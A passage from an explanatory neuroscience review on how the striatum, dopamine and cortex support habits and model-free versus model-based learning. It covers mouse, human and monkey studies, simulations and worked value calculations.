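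A learner like this could never find food by itself, because it would repeat whatever it happened to do first. It needs a goal-directed system to make good choices that it can copy. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*. For 1,000 trials, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was. Then the reward rates were swapped. The goal-directed system soon preferred B, but the habit system kept favouring A until the simulated animal had been choosing B consistently for some time.

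The value-free model reproduces insensitivity to devaluation, the persistence of habits when food starts to arrive regardless of what the animal does, and the tendency of people and animals to repeat earlier choices whatever the outcome. Cached values explain some of the same facts, so a good fit to behaviour doesn't show which account is right.

Brain signals that resemble model-free values and prediction errors appear largely in the same areas as model-based ones, including the ventral and dorsomedial striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex (just above the eyes). Goal-directed behaviour depends on these areas, and habits mostly depend on others. Miller and colleagues conclude from this anatomy that model-free and model-based learning may both belong to the goal-directed system, since both estimate value, and that habits are separate from it. Some of this evidence comes from a two-step choice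 task whose interpretation is disputed, so the argument is suggestive at best. A stronger test would be to look for the teaching signal that a value-free habit needs.

### A teaching signal for repetition

The term in square brackets in the habit rule, 1 − H(s,a), is an action prediction error. It is large when an animal does something unusual for the situation and close to zero when it does what it always does. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues found dopamine activity with this pattern in the tail (the rearmost part) of the mouse striatum (*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, 2025).

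Their mice started each trial by poking their noses into a central port, which set off a burst of overlapping tones between 5 and 40 kHz. The mouse could get water from a port on one side if the tones were mostly low, and from a port on the other side if they were mostly high. Silencing the tail of the striatum with a drug made trained mice worse at the task, while silencing the dorsomedial striatum didn't. When the team destroyed the tail before training, 11 mice learned more slowly than 10 controls and never became as good. Removing only the dopamine neurons that project there had the same effect.

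The team then measured dopamine with a fluorescent sensor. In the ventral striatum, it rose and fell with reward, as a reward prediction error should. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mouse moved towards the opposite side of its body, and barely responded to water. The tail signal shrank as the mice learned which way to go, even after the researchers allowed for changes in speed and turning angle, which suggests it wasn't just a movement signal. It was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice after the same sound the time before. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the same movement produced a larger signal again. Giving the mice more or less water than they expected did not significantly change the tail signal.

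To find out whether this dopamine drives learning, the researchers used light to release more of it on one side of the brain as mice made their choices. Over a session, the mice became biased towards the side opposite the stimulation. The light didn't shift their choices that way on the same trial, so the bias looks like learning. Releasing dopamine in the tail when the outcome arrived had no such effect. The mice also didn't seek out or avoid a place where they received the stimulation, which suggests they found it neither pleasant nor unpleasant. In a separate test where mice chose freely between ports, extra dopamine in the ventral striatum drew them to the port where they received it, but extra dopamine in the tail didn't.

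Natural variation in dopamine supported the same conclusion. After a large dopamine response in the tail of the striatum, a mouse was more likely to repeat its choice, and its next path to the port was more like the last one.

Greenstreet and colleagues simulated a learner with a value-based system, trained by reward prediction errors, and a value-free system, trained by action prediction errors. The value-based system could learn the task alone, but it learned faster when combined with the value-free system, because the value-free system reinforced choices that had already become consistent. The value-free system learned nothing useful by itself. The simulation also suggests how control could pass to a habit without the brain comparing how uncertain each system is. If the connections in the value-based actor fade once rewards are no longer surprising, the value-free system then controls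 behavior.

The results in mice fitted this account. Silencing cells in the tail had no significant effect on choices early in training, but consistently affected them once the mice were more than about 65% correct.

These results are strong evidence that some dopamine in the striatum trains actions without regard to value, but it is less clear how widely this applies. The task tested how mice match sounds to movements, while the classic work on habits used levers and devalued food. Yin and colleagues also damaged the dorsolateral striatum, not the tail. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that movement-related dopamine throughout the striatum may be an action prediction error, yet they found clear reward responses in the rear of the dorsolateral striatum, right next to the tail.

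Eight mice meant for the tail recordings also showed reward responses. Greenstreet's team excluded them because it judged that the fibres had missed the target, and it imaged six of the eight brains to check. Other laboratories have also found that reward doesn't activate dopamine in the tail, so the exclusion probably doesn't explain the result. But those laboratories found responses to threats, such as loud sounds and puffs of air, and Greenstreet's team also saw threat responses in its mice. Separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals.

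### Do people learn from reward by trial and error?

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, looked for model-free learning in people and did not find it. She analysed seven datasets with 594 participants, including children and people with schizophrenia. In each block of the task, people learned which of three keys went with each of two to six pictures, and the computer told them whether each answer was correct. People can hold two pictures and their keys in working memory, the small amount of information a person keeps actively in mind. With six, they have to rely more on a slower process, which researchers had taken to be model-free learning.

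Each picture had two wrong keys. A model-free learner who had tried one and been told it was wrong would lower its value, so her next mistake on that picture should more often be with the other wrong key. People avoided their old mistakes when there were few pictures, but with six pictures they showed no sign of this in four of the five datasets that went up to six. In two datasets, when people made a mistake late in learning with many pictures, they tended to press whichever wrong key they had pressed more often before.

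Models that combined working memory with ordinary reinforcement learning couldn't reproduce this, even when Collins let the slow process ignore bad outcomes. In the best model, the slow process treated every outcome as a success. Replacing r with 1 in the rule V ← V + α(r − V) gives the habit rule above, so the slow process recorded how often a person had pressed a key for a picture, regardless of whether the key was right. The same kind of model was also best in a version of the task with 34 people where the feedback was sometimes misleading, which should have encouraged people to average their rewards over many trials.

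Alone, working memory runs out of capacity and the habit process performs at chance. Together they learn well, because working memory steers people towards good choices often enough for the habit process to learn them. In Collins's simulations of a task with two options, the resulting habit looked much like the product of reinforcement learning. Most laboratory tasks offer only two options, so researchers could easily have mistaken such a habit for reinforcement learning.

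Other recent work also questions the standard picture, but doesn't agree with Collins in every detail. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) describes programs, found by an automated search, that predict how people choose among four keys for points. In the simplified programs, the latest reward for a key replaced its old value, as in working memory. But the values of the keys a person hadn't chosen drifted gradually towards an average of recent rewards, which a purely value-free habit doesn't have. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, also question whether a handful of gradually updated quantities can explain how people learn from reward.

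Collins's data don't rule out model-free learning. A model with all three processes fitted less well than her preferred one, but it could reproduce the pattern of errors. She considers several ways to reconcile her results with the evidence from the striatum. The striatum's circuits may support a more deliberate kind of reward learning that relies on working memory, while habits form through connections within the cortex. The striatum may also learn model-free values that have little influence on behaviour in tasks like hers. Or working memory itself may depend on the brain's reward-learning circuits. She thinks this last idea is unlikely, because people tested later, when working memory can't help, still choose in ways that depend on the slow process. Her tasks also involve only a dozen or so presses per picture, so the results may not apply to habits built over years, such as driving the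 same route for a decade.

### Do the basal ganglia do model-free reinforcement learning?

No single algorithm describes learning throughout the basal ganglia. Model-free reinforcement learning fits the ventral striatum best, where dopamine resembles a reward prediction error and could train a critic. It doesn't fit the dorsomedial striatum, which rats need to act on an outcome's current value. Learning in the tail of the striatum uses no model, but it isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense because it doesn't depend on reward. The dorsolateral striatum is the most disputed. Rats need it to form habits, but nobody has yet shown whether those habits are cached values, learned repetitions or a mixture.

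This is awkward for both the usual form of the division-of-labour view and the whole-system view. Byrnes explains the habit of walking to the shelf by saying that the walk has taken on some of the candy's value. But if habits are value-free, he walks there because he has walked there before, regardless of how good the striatum estimates the walk to be.

An action that someone repeats many times without ever being rewarded should become a habit if repetition is enough, but not if habits depend on acquired value. The people in Collins's study who returned to the same wrong keys are a small piece of evidence that such actions do become habits.

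## How could the cortex and the basal ganglia work as one model-based system?

A temporal-difference learner attaches values to whatever its inputs describe. If they describe only what an animal can see, the learner will keep valuing a lever after its food has turned bad. But if the cortex also supplies inferred situations or imagined outcomes, the same learning rule can produce flexible behaviour. Researchers have proposed several such designs, which differ in what the cortex sends to the basal ganglia and whether it sends it while the animal is choosing or beforehand, at rest.

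### Learning values for inferred states

In the simplest design, the cortex infers a latent state, and the basal ganglia learn how good that state is and what to do in it. This design would explain the monkeys' dopamine responses to the left and right targets. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, compared it with the behaviour of highly trained mice. On each trial, a mouse poked its nose into a left or a right port, and then one of two reward ports, up or down, lit up. Each first choice led to one reward port 80% of the time and to the other 20% of the time. For a stretch of trials, one reward port gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and later these probabilities swapped. In some stretches, both ports gave a reward half the time. A mouse could therefore do well by inferring which reward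 port was currently better and keeping track of when this changed.

Suppose a mouse has no idea which port is good, so each is worth 0.5 to it, and it then finds a reward at the up port. Leaving aside the stretches when both ports pay equally, the probability that up is the good port becomes

P(up is good | reward at up) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The up port is now worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the down port is worth 0.32. The down port has lost value even though the mouse hasn't visited it. A learner that stored a separate value for each port, with a learning rate of α = 0.5, would have raised the up port's value to 0.75 and left the down port's at 0.5.

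The mice's dopamine responses followed the first pattern. After a reward at one port, dopamine rose less when the other port lit up on the next trial. The responses also looked much like reward prediction errors, so the team tested whether they taught the mice which side to choose next. The team used light to activate dopamine neurons just as a sound announced the outcome. This had no significant effect on the next choice, and the evidence was about 20 to 1 against the idea that the stimulation acted like a reward. Inhibiting the neurons had no effect either. In other settings, the stimulation did reinforce behavior. The same mice would poke a port to receive it, and when it came just after a left or right choice, they were more likely to repeat that choice.

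Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced these results with two connected artificial neural networks. The first represents the prefrontal cortex. Its activity feeds back into the network, which learns only to predict what it will observe next. The second represents the basal ganglia. It receives the first network's activity as input and contains an actor and a critic that learn from reward prediction errors. After training, the team froze all the connections. The model still switched sides when the good port changed, because the cortical network's activity kept track of which port was good.

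The model also explains why stimulation at the outcome had no effect. A burst of dopamine strengthens the action the animal has just taken in the state it was in, and by then that action was a poke at a lit reward port. Strengthening that action doesn't affect whether the animal goes left or right at the start of the next trial. On this account, a reward changes the next choice because the cortex learns something about the world from it.

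The simulated mouse's choices resembled those of a planner, although it never looked ahead before choosing. The cortical network made its prediction only after the model had selected an action, and used it only for training. This design can apply only values that it has already learned for a state. The mice had been through many swaps, so they could have learned those values. But a rat whose food has made it ill for the first time has never pressed the lever in that situation, so its striatum has no suitable value to use.

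### Scoring one thought at a time

Byrnes's design can cope with a new situation, because the striatum evaluates thoughts as well as circumstances. Suppose someone is downstairs and feels cold.

1. The cortex generates a thought, such as "I'll go and put on my sweater". Her senses and her world model limit what she can think. She can imagine a cat on her desk, for example, but she can't simply decide to see one there.
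2. The striatum and related areas, including part of the amygdala, predict what will follow from the thought. One prediction is an overall score for how good the thought is, which Byrnes calls its valence. Others concern particular bodily events and reactions.
3. The hypothalamus and brainstem receive these predictions, along with their own information about matters such as pain and hunger. They either accept the striatum's score or override it with one of their own. (Byrnes suspects that they often do something in between.)
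4. If the final score is high, the thought persists, and it can produce movements and further thoughts. If the score is low, the cortex drops the thought and generates another.
5. The final score also serves as a teaching signal. The striatum learns to predict it more accurately, and the cortex learns to generate thoughts that score well. The cortex separately improves its world model by predicting sensory input.

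In this design the cortex is both the model and the actor, and the striatum is the critic. The rule for training the critic differs slightly from the standard one. If V is the striatum's score for the current thought, it changes by

V ← V + α(T − V)

When the hypothalamus and brainstem override the striatum, the target T is their own score. When they don't, T is the striatum's own prediction a moment later. The striatum therefore learns to predict the score at the next override, whereas a standard critic predicts the sum of all future rewards. Byrnes thinks the brain is closer to his version, though probably not identical to it. He points out that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad as one that hurts for 20. The two rules give the same values when a single reward comes at the end, as in the lever example without discounting.

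Using thoughts as the critic's input also speeds up learning. In the lever example, value spread back by only one state per trial. Walking upstairs to fetch a sweater involves a long series of sights and movements, but the thought of the sweater is present throughout. When the sweater feels good, the critic can attach value to that thought in a single step. The thought is then rewarding enough to motivate the climb next time.

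Byrnes thinks that people and other vertebrates compare plans mainly by considering them in turn. His example is a fish that is swimming left to its cave and sees a path to a reef on its right. The thought of going to the reef briefly replaces the thought of going to the cave. If the reef thought scores better, the fish turns right, and if it scores worse, the cave thought returns and the fish swims on. Byrnes argues that the two thoughts can't both be fully active, because each is a pattern across much of the cortex and they need many of the same neurons. Small groups of neurons can still explore alternatives in parallel before one pattern becomes dominant.

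Byrnes presents all this as his best guess. He supports the one-at-a-time comparison mostly with introspection, and also with recordings suggesting that rats at a fork in a maze imagine the two paths one after the other. His account doesn't show whether such a loop could learn to make good decisions, but a group of computational neuroscientists had already simulated a similar loop.

### A simulated loop of proposals and predictions

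In *Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making*, Herd, Krueger and colleagues (2019) divide the work among four components. A proposer in the cortex suggests one plan, based on the current situation and goal. A predictor, in other parts of the cortex and sometimes the hippocampal region, predicts the plan's outcome. An actor in the basal ganglia then accepts or rejects the plan. If the plan is rejected, the proposer suggests another. Once the animal has carried out a plan, a critic that includes the amygdala and ventral striatum compares the reward with its own prediction. The resulting dopamine signal trains the actor and the proposer, while the predictor learns from the actual outcome.

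Their terms don't quite match Byrnes's. Their actor evaluates a plan in advance, which the striatum does as the critic in Byrnes's account. Their critic evaluates only the outcome.

The team tested the model on an abstract task with ten situations, five plans and four goals. In a given situation, each plan always led to the same result, and each result always produced the same outcome, such as food or water. The model earned a reward if the outcome matched its current goal. It could reject up to five plans in a row before it had to give up. The team withheld four of the 40 combinations of situation and goal during training, to test the model on combinations not used in training.

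The predictor worked in two stages. The first predicted the result of a plan, and the second predicted the outcome and whether it would be rewarding given the current goal. The basal ganglia received only this last prediction, as a single number for how good the plan looked. The team then removed or simplified parts of the model to see what each contributed. The table shows how often each version chose a successful plan, compared with about 32% by chance.

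| Version | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 93.0% | 62.9% |
| Plans proposed at random | Over 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Predicts only how good a plan is | 88.4% | 27.7% |
| Predicts result, outcome and value in one stage | 81.7% | 40.4% |
| No prediction | 70.6% | 27.0% |

In the version without prediction, the basal ganglia work as a purely model-free learner. This version did little better than chance until the researchers made it harder for the actor to accept a plan, and it reached 70.6% only when they also punished failures. On new combinations it was no better than guessing. The version that predicted only a plan's value had the same problem, even though the researchers gave it four times as many units in each predictive layer and some training in advance. It had learned which plans suited which combinations, but not why. The full model could judge a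 new combination by combining separate pieces of knowledge, such as where a plan leads and what is there.

The full model nevertheless did much worse on new combinations than the version with random proposals. With practice, its proposer learned to suggest a successful plan first about 60% of the time, which sped up decisions. The basal ganglia learned that the first suggestion was usually good and became too ready to accept it, even on new combinations, where the proposer's suggestions were only guesses. Practice had made the model faster and less flexible, much as happens when animals form habits, without a second controller taking over.

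The results depend on generous assumptions. Herd and colleagues built the two stages of prediction to match the structure of the task, and they say it is an open question how a brain would discover such stages. The model also has no mechanism for deciding when a prediction is worth the time. O'Reilly, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum*, suggest that a similar loop makes this decision. The basal ganglia would accept or reject "think one step further" the way they do any other plan, so a long deliberation would consist of many quick, habit-like decisions.

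Recordings from monkeys give some support to the idea that the brain considers plans one at a time. In an experiment by Rich and Wallis, discussed by Herd and colleagues, monkeys chose between two options while the researchers recorded activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. The activity switched back and forth between the options, and when one was strongly represented, the other was weakly represented. The simulated value signal in Herd and colleagues' model behaved similarly, but it had to, because they designed the model to consider one plan at a time. The recordings also can't show whether the basal ganglia scored the options.

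### The lever and the pellet again

These designs suggest another explanation for the rat that keeps pressing for food it no longer wants. After three trials, its critic valued the lever at 0.5 and the food hopper at 0.875. Suppose the rat later eats a pellet well away from the lever and the pellet makes it ill, so the critic now scores "eating the pellet" at −1. Ordinary temporal-difference learning could produce that score, because the rat ate the pellet before it became ill.

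The rat now returns to the lever. If the cortex presents the imagined outcome, eating a pellet, the critic returns −1 and the rat refuses to press. If the cortex presents only the lever, the critic returns the old value of 0.5 and the rat presses. The critic and its stored values are the same in both cases, so the critic's input determines whether the rat's behaviour is goal-directed or habitual.

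There can also be cases in between. Suppose the cortex represents the lever at full strength and the pellet at strength p, between 0 and 1, and the critic simply adds up the values:

score = 0.5 − p

The rat then presses if p is below 0.5 and refuses if p is above 0.5. A distracted or hurried rat might think of the pellet too faintly to stop itself from pressing. Imagining the future also isn't enough if the rat thinks only as far as the hopper, because the critic then returns 0.875, which is an even stronger reason to press.

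O'Reilly and colleagues argue that a model-free learner can receive goals and bodily states as inputs. If it does, its choices can be goal-directed even though it only looks up learned values. "Model-free" describes how the basal ganglia evaluate their input, and the behaviour of the whole animal depends on what that input contains.

The rat could have the same kind of critic circuit in several loops, each with its own input, rather than one critic that receives different inputs at different times. O'Reilly, Russin and Herd argue in *Computational models of motivated frontal function* that the important differences are between these loops, not between the cortex and the basal ganglia. In their account, the loop through the orbitofrontal cortex carries information about outcomes, while a loop through the supplementary motor areas can select well-practised movements from current sensory input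 alone. Animals with orbitofrontal damage are worse at avoiding actions that lead to a devalued food, as one would expect if their critic no longer received the imagined outcome.

If the dorsomedial striatum receives predicted outcomes and the dorsolateral striatum mostly doesn't, this could also explain why damage to the two areas has opposite effects in rats. But the explanation assumes that the habitual rat presses because of the lever's value of 0.5. If habits come from repetition alone, as some evidence from mice and people suggests, the rat would press even if the critic gave the lever no value.

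### Planning that the prefrontal cortex learns

In the designs so far, the basal ganglia evaluate states or plans while the animal is choosing. Reward learning could instead train the prefrontal cortex to evaluate them itself. Wang and colleagues trained a network based on this idea.

The network learned slowly by changing its connections and quickly through its activity. In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Li and Mattar (2022) relate these two processes to the brain. The striatum runs a model-free algorithm by changing connections, while the prefrontal cortex is thought to run a model-based one through its activity.

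Millidge compares the prefrontal cortex to a controller that learns, through reward, which prompts to give a language model. The rest of the cortex corresponds to the language model, and each planned step takes many rounds of activity. The basal ganglia supply values and candidate actions but don't carry out the plan's steps.

Byrnes objected to calling this meta-learning, arguing that learning to use flashcards is like learning any other abstract action, such as flattering vain, powerful people. Millidge largely agreed. They are right about flashcards, but Wang and colleagues' network learned in a different way. Someone who has learned to use flashcards presumably still memorizes each card by changing connections in her brain, whereas the network learned which option was better without changing any connections. It seems reasonable to have a name for that kind of learning.

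Reward may not produce this ability, however. The cortical network in Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' model also adapted through its activity alone, but it had learned only to predict observations. Only the basal ganglia network had learned from reward. So cortex that has never received a reward signal could still supply the fast part of learning.

### Training cached values offline

Cached values might also change while an animal is resting. Neurons in the hippocampus that were active during an experience sometimes become active again later, which neuroscientists call replay. Replay could train the basal ganglia on remembered or simulated events, much as the DYNA method does. The hippocampus and cortex would supply a sequence of states and outcomes, and the striatum would update its values as though the animal were experiencing them.

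Suppose the rat that fell ill is resting in its cage, and its brain replays the lever, the hopper and the pellet in that order, with the pellet now worth −1 and α = 0.5 as before. Over three replays, the lever's value goes from 0.5 to 0.69, then to 0.31, and then to −0.11. It rises at first, as it would on a real visit, because the hopper still has its old value. If the brain replays the sequence backwards, the hopper's value falls before the lever's is updated, so the lever's value goes from 0.5 to 0.22 and then to −0.16 in two replays. Either way, the lever's cached value has already changed, so the rat can later refuse the lever without thinking about the pellet.

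The order and choice of replays therefore matter. In models by Mattar and Daw (2018) and by Jensen and colleagues (2024), a simulated animal can pause to replay experiences instead of acting. It learns faster if it chooses the right sequences and balances replaying and exploring well.

Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Cortex and subcortex play distinct roles over learning*, question whether the brain needs replay to spread value backwards. A model-free learner can update every state it has just passed through as soon as a reward arrives, either by working backwards through them or by keeping a fading trace of each. This is a good objection when a rat has just pressed the lever and found food, but it doesn't apply when the rat fell ill somewhere else. In that case the rat hasn't just been to the lever, so its real experience gives a model-free learner no path from the illness back to the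 lever, whereas a simulated visit would provide one.

### When the cortex can't remember everything

Farrell and Toyoizumi also consider what the cortex should learn when it can't store a complete model. In their simulations, a model-based learner representing the cortex works alongside a model-free learner representing subcortical structures. The simulated animal moves through a branching tree and can find a reward only at the tips. At each fork it chooses between two actions, which lead to the next two branches with different probabilities.

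The model-based learner can track only a limited number of these probabilities. Where it has some knowledge of an action's consequences, it plans. Where it has none, it uses the model-free learner's cached value:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a)[r(s′) + γV(s′)] if it tracks any consequence of action a in state s

Q(s,a) = the cached value, otherwise

The animal estimates P and r from experience. V(s′) is the average value of the actions available in the next state, weighted by how likely the animal is to take each one. If the animal tracks only some of an action's consequences, it treats the others as leading to no reward, so it tends to undervalue that action.

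The researchers compared two strategies for using the limited memory. MaxReward prioritizes transitions that have led to reward. MaxReach prioritizes those nearest the start, whether or not they have led to reward, because they help the animal reach any part of the tree.

A small calculation shows why knowing the early transitions is useful. Suppose there are two forks between the start and a tip, and at every fork one action leads left 70% of the time and the other 30%. The animal has to reach one of the four tips, chosen at random. If it knows only how the first fork works, it can reach the correct half of the tree 70% of the time but must guess at the next fork, so it succeeds 35% of the time. If it knows only how one of the later forks works, it succeeds 30% of the time, because that knowledge doesn't help when the goal is in the other half. With no knowledge, it succeeds 25% of the time.

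In the main simulations, the reward stayed in one place for 200 attempts and then moved. In a tree like this one, with room to track four transitions, MaxReward did better until the reward moved. MaxReach then did better for about 25 attempts before MaxReward overtook it. With room for six transitions, the two strategies performed equally well.

Farrell and Toyoizumi conclude that if rewards move often, the cortex may do best to learn the general structure of the world and leave reward learning mostly to structures beneath it. They suggest this could explain why the cortex receives less dopamine input than the striatum. Their proposal is closer to the division-of-labour view than Byrnes's design is, since the model-free learner can work by itself. But the planner still relies on cached values where its own knowledge is incomplete, so the two systems aren't simply competing.

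The simulations reset all the cached values to zero when the reward moves, which makes the change unusually easy to handle. A real animal would still have its old values and might keep going back to the old place. The model also has no penalty for planning, so it can't explain why control would pass to a habit after long practice.

The theory makes a testable prediction. People could learn a tree too large to remember in full, and the experimenter could then move the reward. If they have learned the general structure, their choices at the first fork should improve quickly once they find the reward in its new place. If they have tracked only what led to reward, they should learn the new route about as slowly as they learned the original. In simulations, the two strategies usually led to the same choices, and differed clearly only at the first fork just after the reward moved. Farrell and Toyoizumi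 haven't yet run this experiment with people or animals.

### What would tell these designs apart?

A rat's first devaluation is a useful test, because the rat can't have already learned what the lever is worth when pellets make it ill. If the critic only looked up values for inferred states, the rat should keep pressing. Moderately trained rats press less, so inferring states can't be the whole explanation. It would be a more convincing one if rats adjusted only after many devaluations.

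Disrupting each process at a different time could show whether the rat relies on replay or on imagining the outcome at the lever. If replay lowers the lever's cached value before the test, disrupting replay between the illness and the test should make the rat press, while disrupting the rat's representation of the pellet during the test should make little difference. If the rat instead evaluates an imagined pellet when it reaches the lever, the effects should be reversed.

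It is harder to tell whether the striatum scores the imagined pellet or the prefrontal cortex has learned to do so by itself, because recordings from the cortex would show the rat thinking of the pellet either way. Permanent damage to the dorsomedial striatum makes rats insensitive to devaluation, but it could do this by preventing the cortex from learning to plan. A better experiment would be to train healthy rats to press two levers for two different foods, devalue one food, and then silence the dorsomedial striatum briefly, just after the cortex begins to represent an outcome. The rats should no longer favour the lever for the food they still want if the striatum provides the score, but should choose as well as before if the prefrontal cortex does.

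## What does the two-step task show about where each kind of value is computed?

An outcome devaluation test gives only one result per animal, because it depends on the first time a food loses its appeal, but brain recordings need many trials. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) solved this problem with a task in which the outcomes keep changing in value, so every trial gives some evidence about whether the person is planning. Researchers have since used versions of the task with people, monkeys and mice, and have found signs of planning in the striatum as well as the cortex, though a learner that never plans can also produce most of these signs.

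### One win after a rare transition

Each trial has two choices. The first is between A and B. Option A leads to one second stage (brown) 70% of the time and to another (violet) 30%. Option B does the reverse. At either second stage, the person chooses between two further options and then wins some money or doesn't. The probabilities of reaching each second stage stay fixed, but each second-stage option's chance of paying drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

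Suppose someone chooses A, lands in the violet stage, which is rare after A, and wins. To keep the sums short, let each stage have a single value, start every value at 0.5, count the win as 1, and let α = 0.5. The simplest model-free learner credits the win to the first choice. The value of A rises to 0.75 while B stays at 0.5, so the learner tends to choose A again. A model-based learner credits the violet stage, which rises to 0.75, and then works out what each first choice is worth:

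Q(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Q(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

It switches to B, because B is more likely to lead back to violet. The table gives the value of A minus the value of B after each kind of trial on which the learner chose A.

| What happened after choosing A | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Usual stage, win | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Rare stage, win | +0.25 | −0.10 |
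| Usual stage, no win | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| Rare stage, no win | −0.25 | +0.10 |

A model-free learner repeats its first choice after a win, whether the transition was common or rare. A model-based learner also repeats a winning choice after a common transition, but after a rare one it switches if it won and repeats its choice if it didn't. Researchers look for these two patterns in how often people repeat their first choice.

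Direct credit is only one form of model-free learning. Strict temporal-difference learning would update A's value on arrival at the violet stage, when that stage was still worth 0.5. The win would affect A's value only on a later visit, much as value spread back from the hopper to the lever. Daw and colleagues allowed for any mixture of the two, and estimated a value of 0.57 for people on a scale from 0 (strict temporal-difference learning) to 1 (direct credit).

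### Mixed signals in the human striatum

Daw and colleagues tested 17 adults, who each did about 200 trials in a brain scanner. As a group, they showed both patterns. The team then fitted a model in which a weighted average of both learners' values determines the choice. The median weight on the model-based values was 39%, and the middle half of participants ranged from 29% to 59%.

The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which roughly track the activity of nearby neurons. On the standard account, prediction errors in the ventral striatum come from a purely model-free learner. To see how a scan could test this, suppose the person in the example chooses A again and reaches the brown stage, which is worth 0.5. The model-free learner predicted 0.75, so its error is −0.25, while the model-based learner predicted 0.575, so its error is −0.075.

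Model-free and model-based prediction errors are often correlated over a session, so Daw and colleagues used the model-free error as one predictor of brain activity and the difference between the two errors as another. The difference helped to explain activity in the ventral striatum on both sides of the brain, which it should not have done if that region were purely model-free. The model-based part of the signal was also larger in people whose choices were more model-based, although 17 people is a small sample for such a correlation.

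A separate analysis gave weaker support. At the start of a trial, activity in the right ventral striatum was higher if the same choice had been rewarded last time, as one would expect from a cached value. On average, there was no significant evidence that a rare transition reversed this effect, but the reversal was again larger in people who chose in a more model-based way.

A model-based prediction error is puzzling because a planner doesn't need one in this task. It can learn which stage follows each choice and how much reward each stage gives, then calculate the values of A and B from these each time it chooses. Daw and colleagues suggest that a model-based critic might train a model-free actor, which would store the planner's choices and could repeat them later without planning. This is close to the whole-system view, in which the striatum evaluates thoughts generated by the cortex's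 model. However, the blood-oxygen signal in the striatum also reflects input from the cortex, so the model-based part of the signal may not involve dopamine.

Later scanning studies disagree about the model-free signal. Some analyses find no model-free prediction error in the ventral striatum during this task, but *Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies*, a thesis by Weilun Ding, reports both model-based and model-free errors in the striatum in a large sample. *Model-based and model-free valuation signals in the human brain vary markedly*, a related study of 179 people by Ding, Cockburn and colleagues, examined the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the lower front of the brain. Model-based value signals there were strong in people who relied on planning and weak in people who didn't, while model-free signals appeared whichever strategy a person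 used. If that is right, the brain may keep computing cached values even when they have little influence on behaviour.

### Single neurons in two monkeys

Recordings from single neurons avoid the problem of mixed blood-oxygen signals. In *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*, Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026) recorded 661 neurons in two macaques. They sampled two prefrontal areas, the anterior cingulate cortex on the inner surface of each hemisphere and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on the outer surface. They also sampled the caudate and the putamen, which correspond roughly to the dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum of a rat.

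The monkeys used a joystick to choose pictures for juice rewards. Each second-stage picture gave a large drink at once, a small drink after a short delay, or no drink and a long delay. A picture's outcome stayed the same for five to nine trials and then usually changed. Both monkeys behaved like a mixture of a model-based and a model-free learner, with the model-based one dominant.

For every trial, the team calculated how much each first-stage picture would be worth to a model-free learner and to a model-based one, and looked for neurons whose firing varied with those values. By chance, about 10% of neurons would appear to follow only the model-based value, and about 1% would appear to follow both.

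| Area | Neurons recorded | Followed only model-based value | Followed both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 240 | 30% | 18% |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 187 | 19% | 4% |
| Caudate | 115 | 23% | 8% |
| Putamen | 119 | 24% | 5% |

The anterior cingulate cortex was notable, especially for neurons that tracked both model-based and model-free value. It also had the strongest signals for the outcome of the last trial and for whether a transition was common or rare. Its neurons that were most sensitive to outcomes and transitions also carried the most information about which picture the monkey would choose. Some anterior cingulate neurons began to track model-based value about 280 milliseconds before the pictures appeared, whereas neurons that tracked model-free value began only afterwards.

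The striatum doesn't divide as neatly as the rat lesion studies would suggest. Miranda and colleagues emphasize the caudate's role in model-based choice, and in their moment-by-moment analysis, a significant group of neurons followed model-based value in the caudate but not in the putamen. But over the whole period around the choice, the two structures had almost the same share of such neurons. In the putamen, the supposed "habit" region, 24% of neurons followed only model-based value, which a strict division of labour wouldn't predict.

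#### Values that flip in the caudate

Just after the monkeys saw which stage they had reached, caudate activity varied with the pictures' values, which the team calculated as a weighted mixture of model-free and model-based values. After a usual transition, activity rose with the value of the picture the monkey had chosen. After a rare transition, it fell with that picture's value and rose with the value of the other one. None of the other areas showed this pattern. A monkey that chose A and landed in violet is where B would usually have taken it, so B's value is a better guide than A's to what it can expect. Miranda and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that the caudate updates values using knowledge of the task's structure.

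There is a simpler possibility, which is that the caudate just signals how good the current stage is. Let the brown stage be worth b and the violet stage v. A planner's values are then Q(A) = 0.7b + 0.3v and Q(B) = 0.3b + 0.7v. Solving these for v gives

v = 1.75 Q(B) − 0.75 Q(A)

A neuron that fires in proportion to v would therefore seem to correlate positively with the value of B and negatively with the value of A. After a usual transition to brown, the signs are reversed. The team found this flip. Their mixed values would give different numbers but probably the same signs. The flip doesn't show that the caudate used the transition probabilities, because a model-free critic can store each stage's value and look it up on arrival.

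#### Prediction errors that both learners share

When the monkeys learned the outcome of a trial, neurons in both the caudate and the putamen tended to fire more if it was good, and less if the previous outcome had also been good. A prediction error changes in the same way, because it is the outcome minus the expected outcome, and a good outcome on the previous trial raises the expectation. In the anterior cingulate cortex, by contrast, activity fell as the outcome improved.

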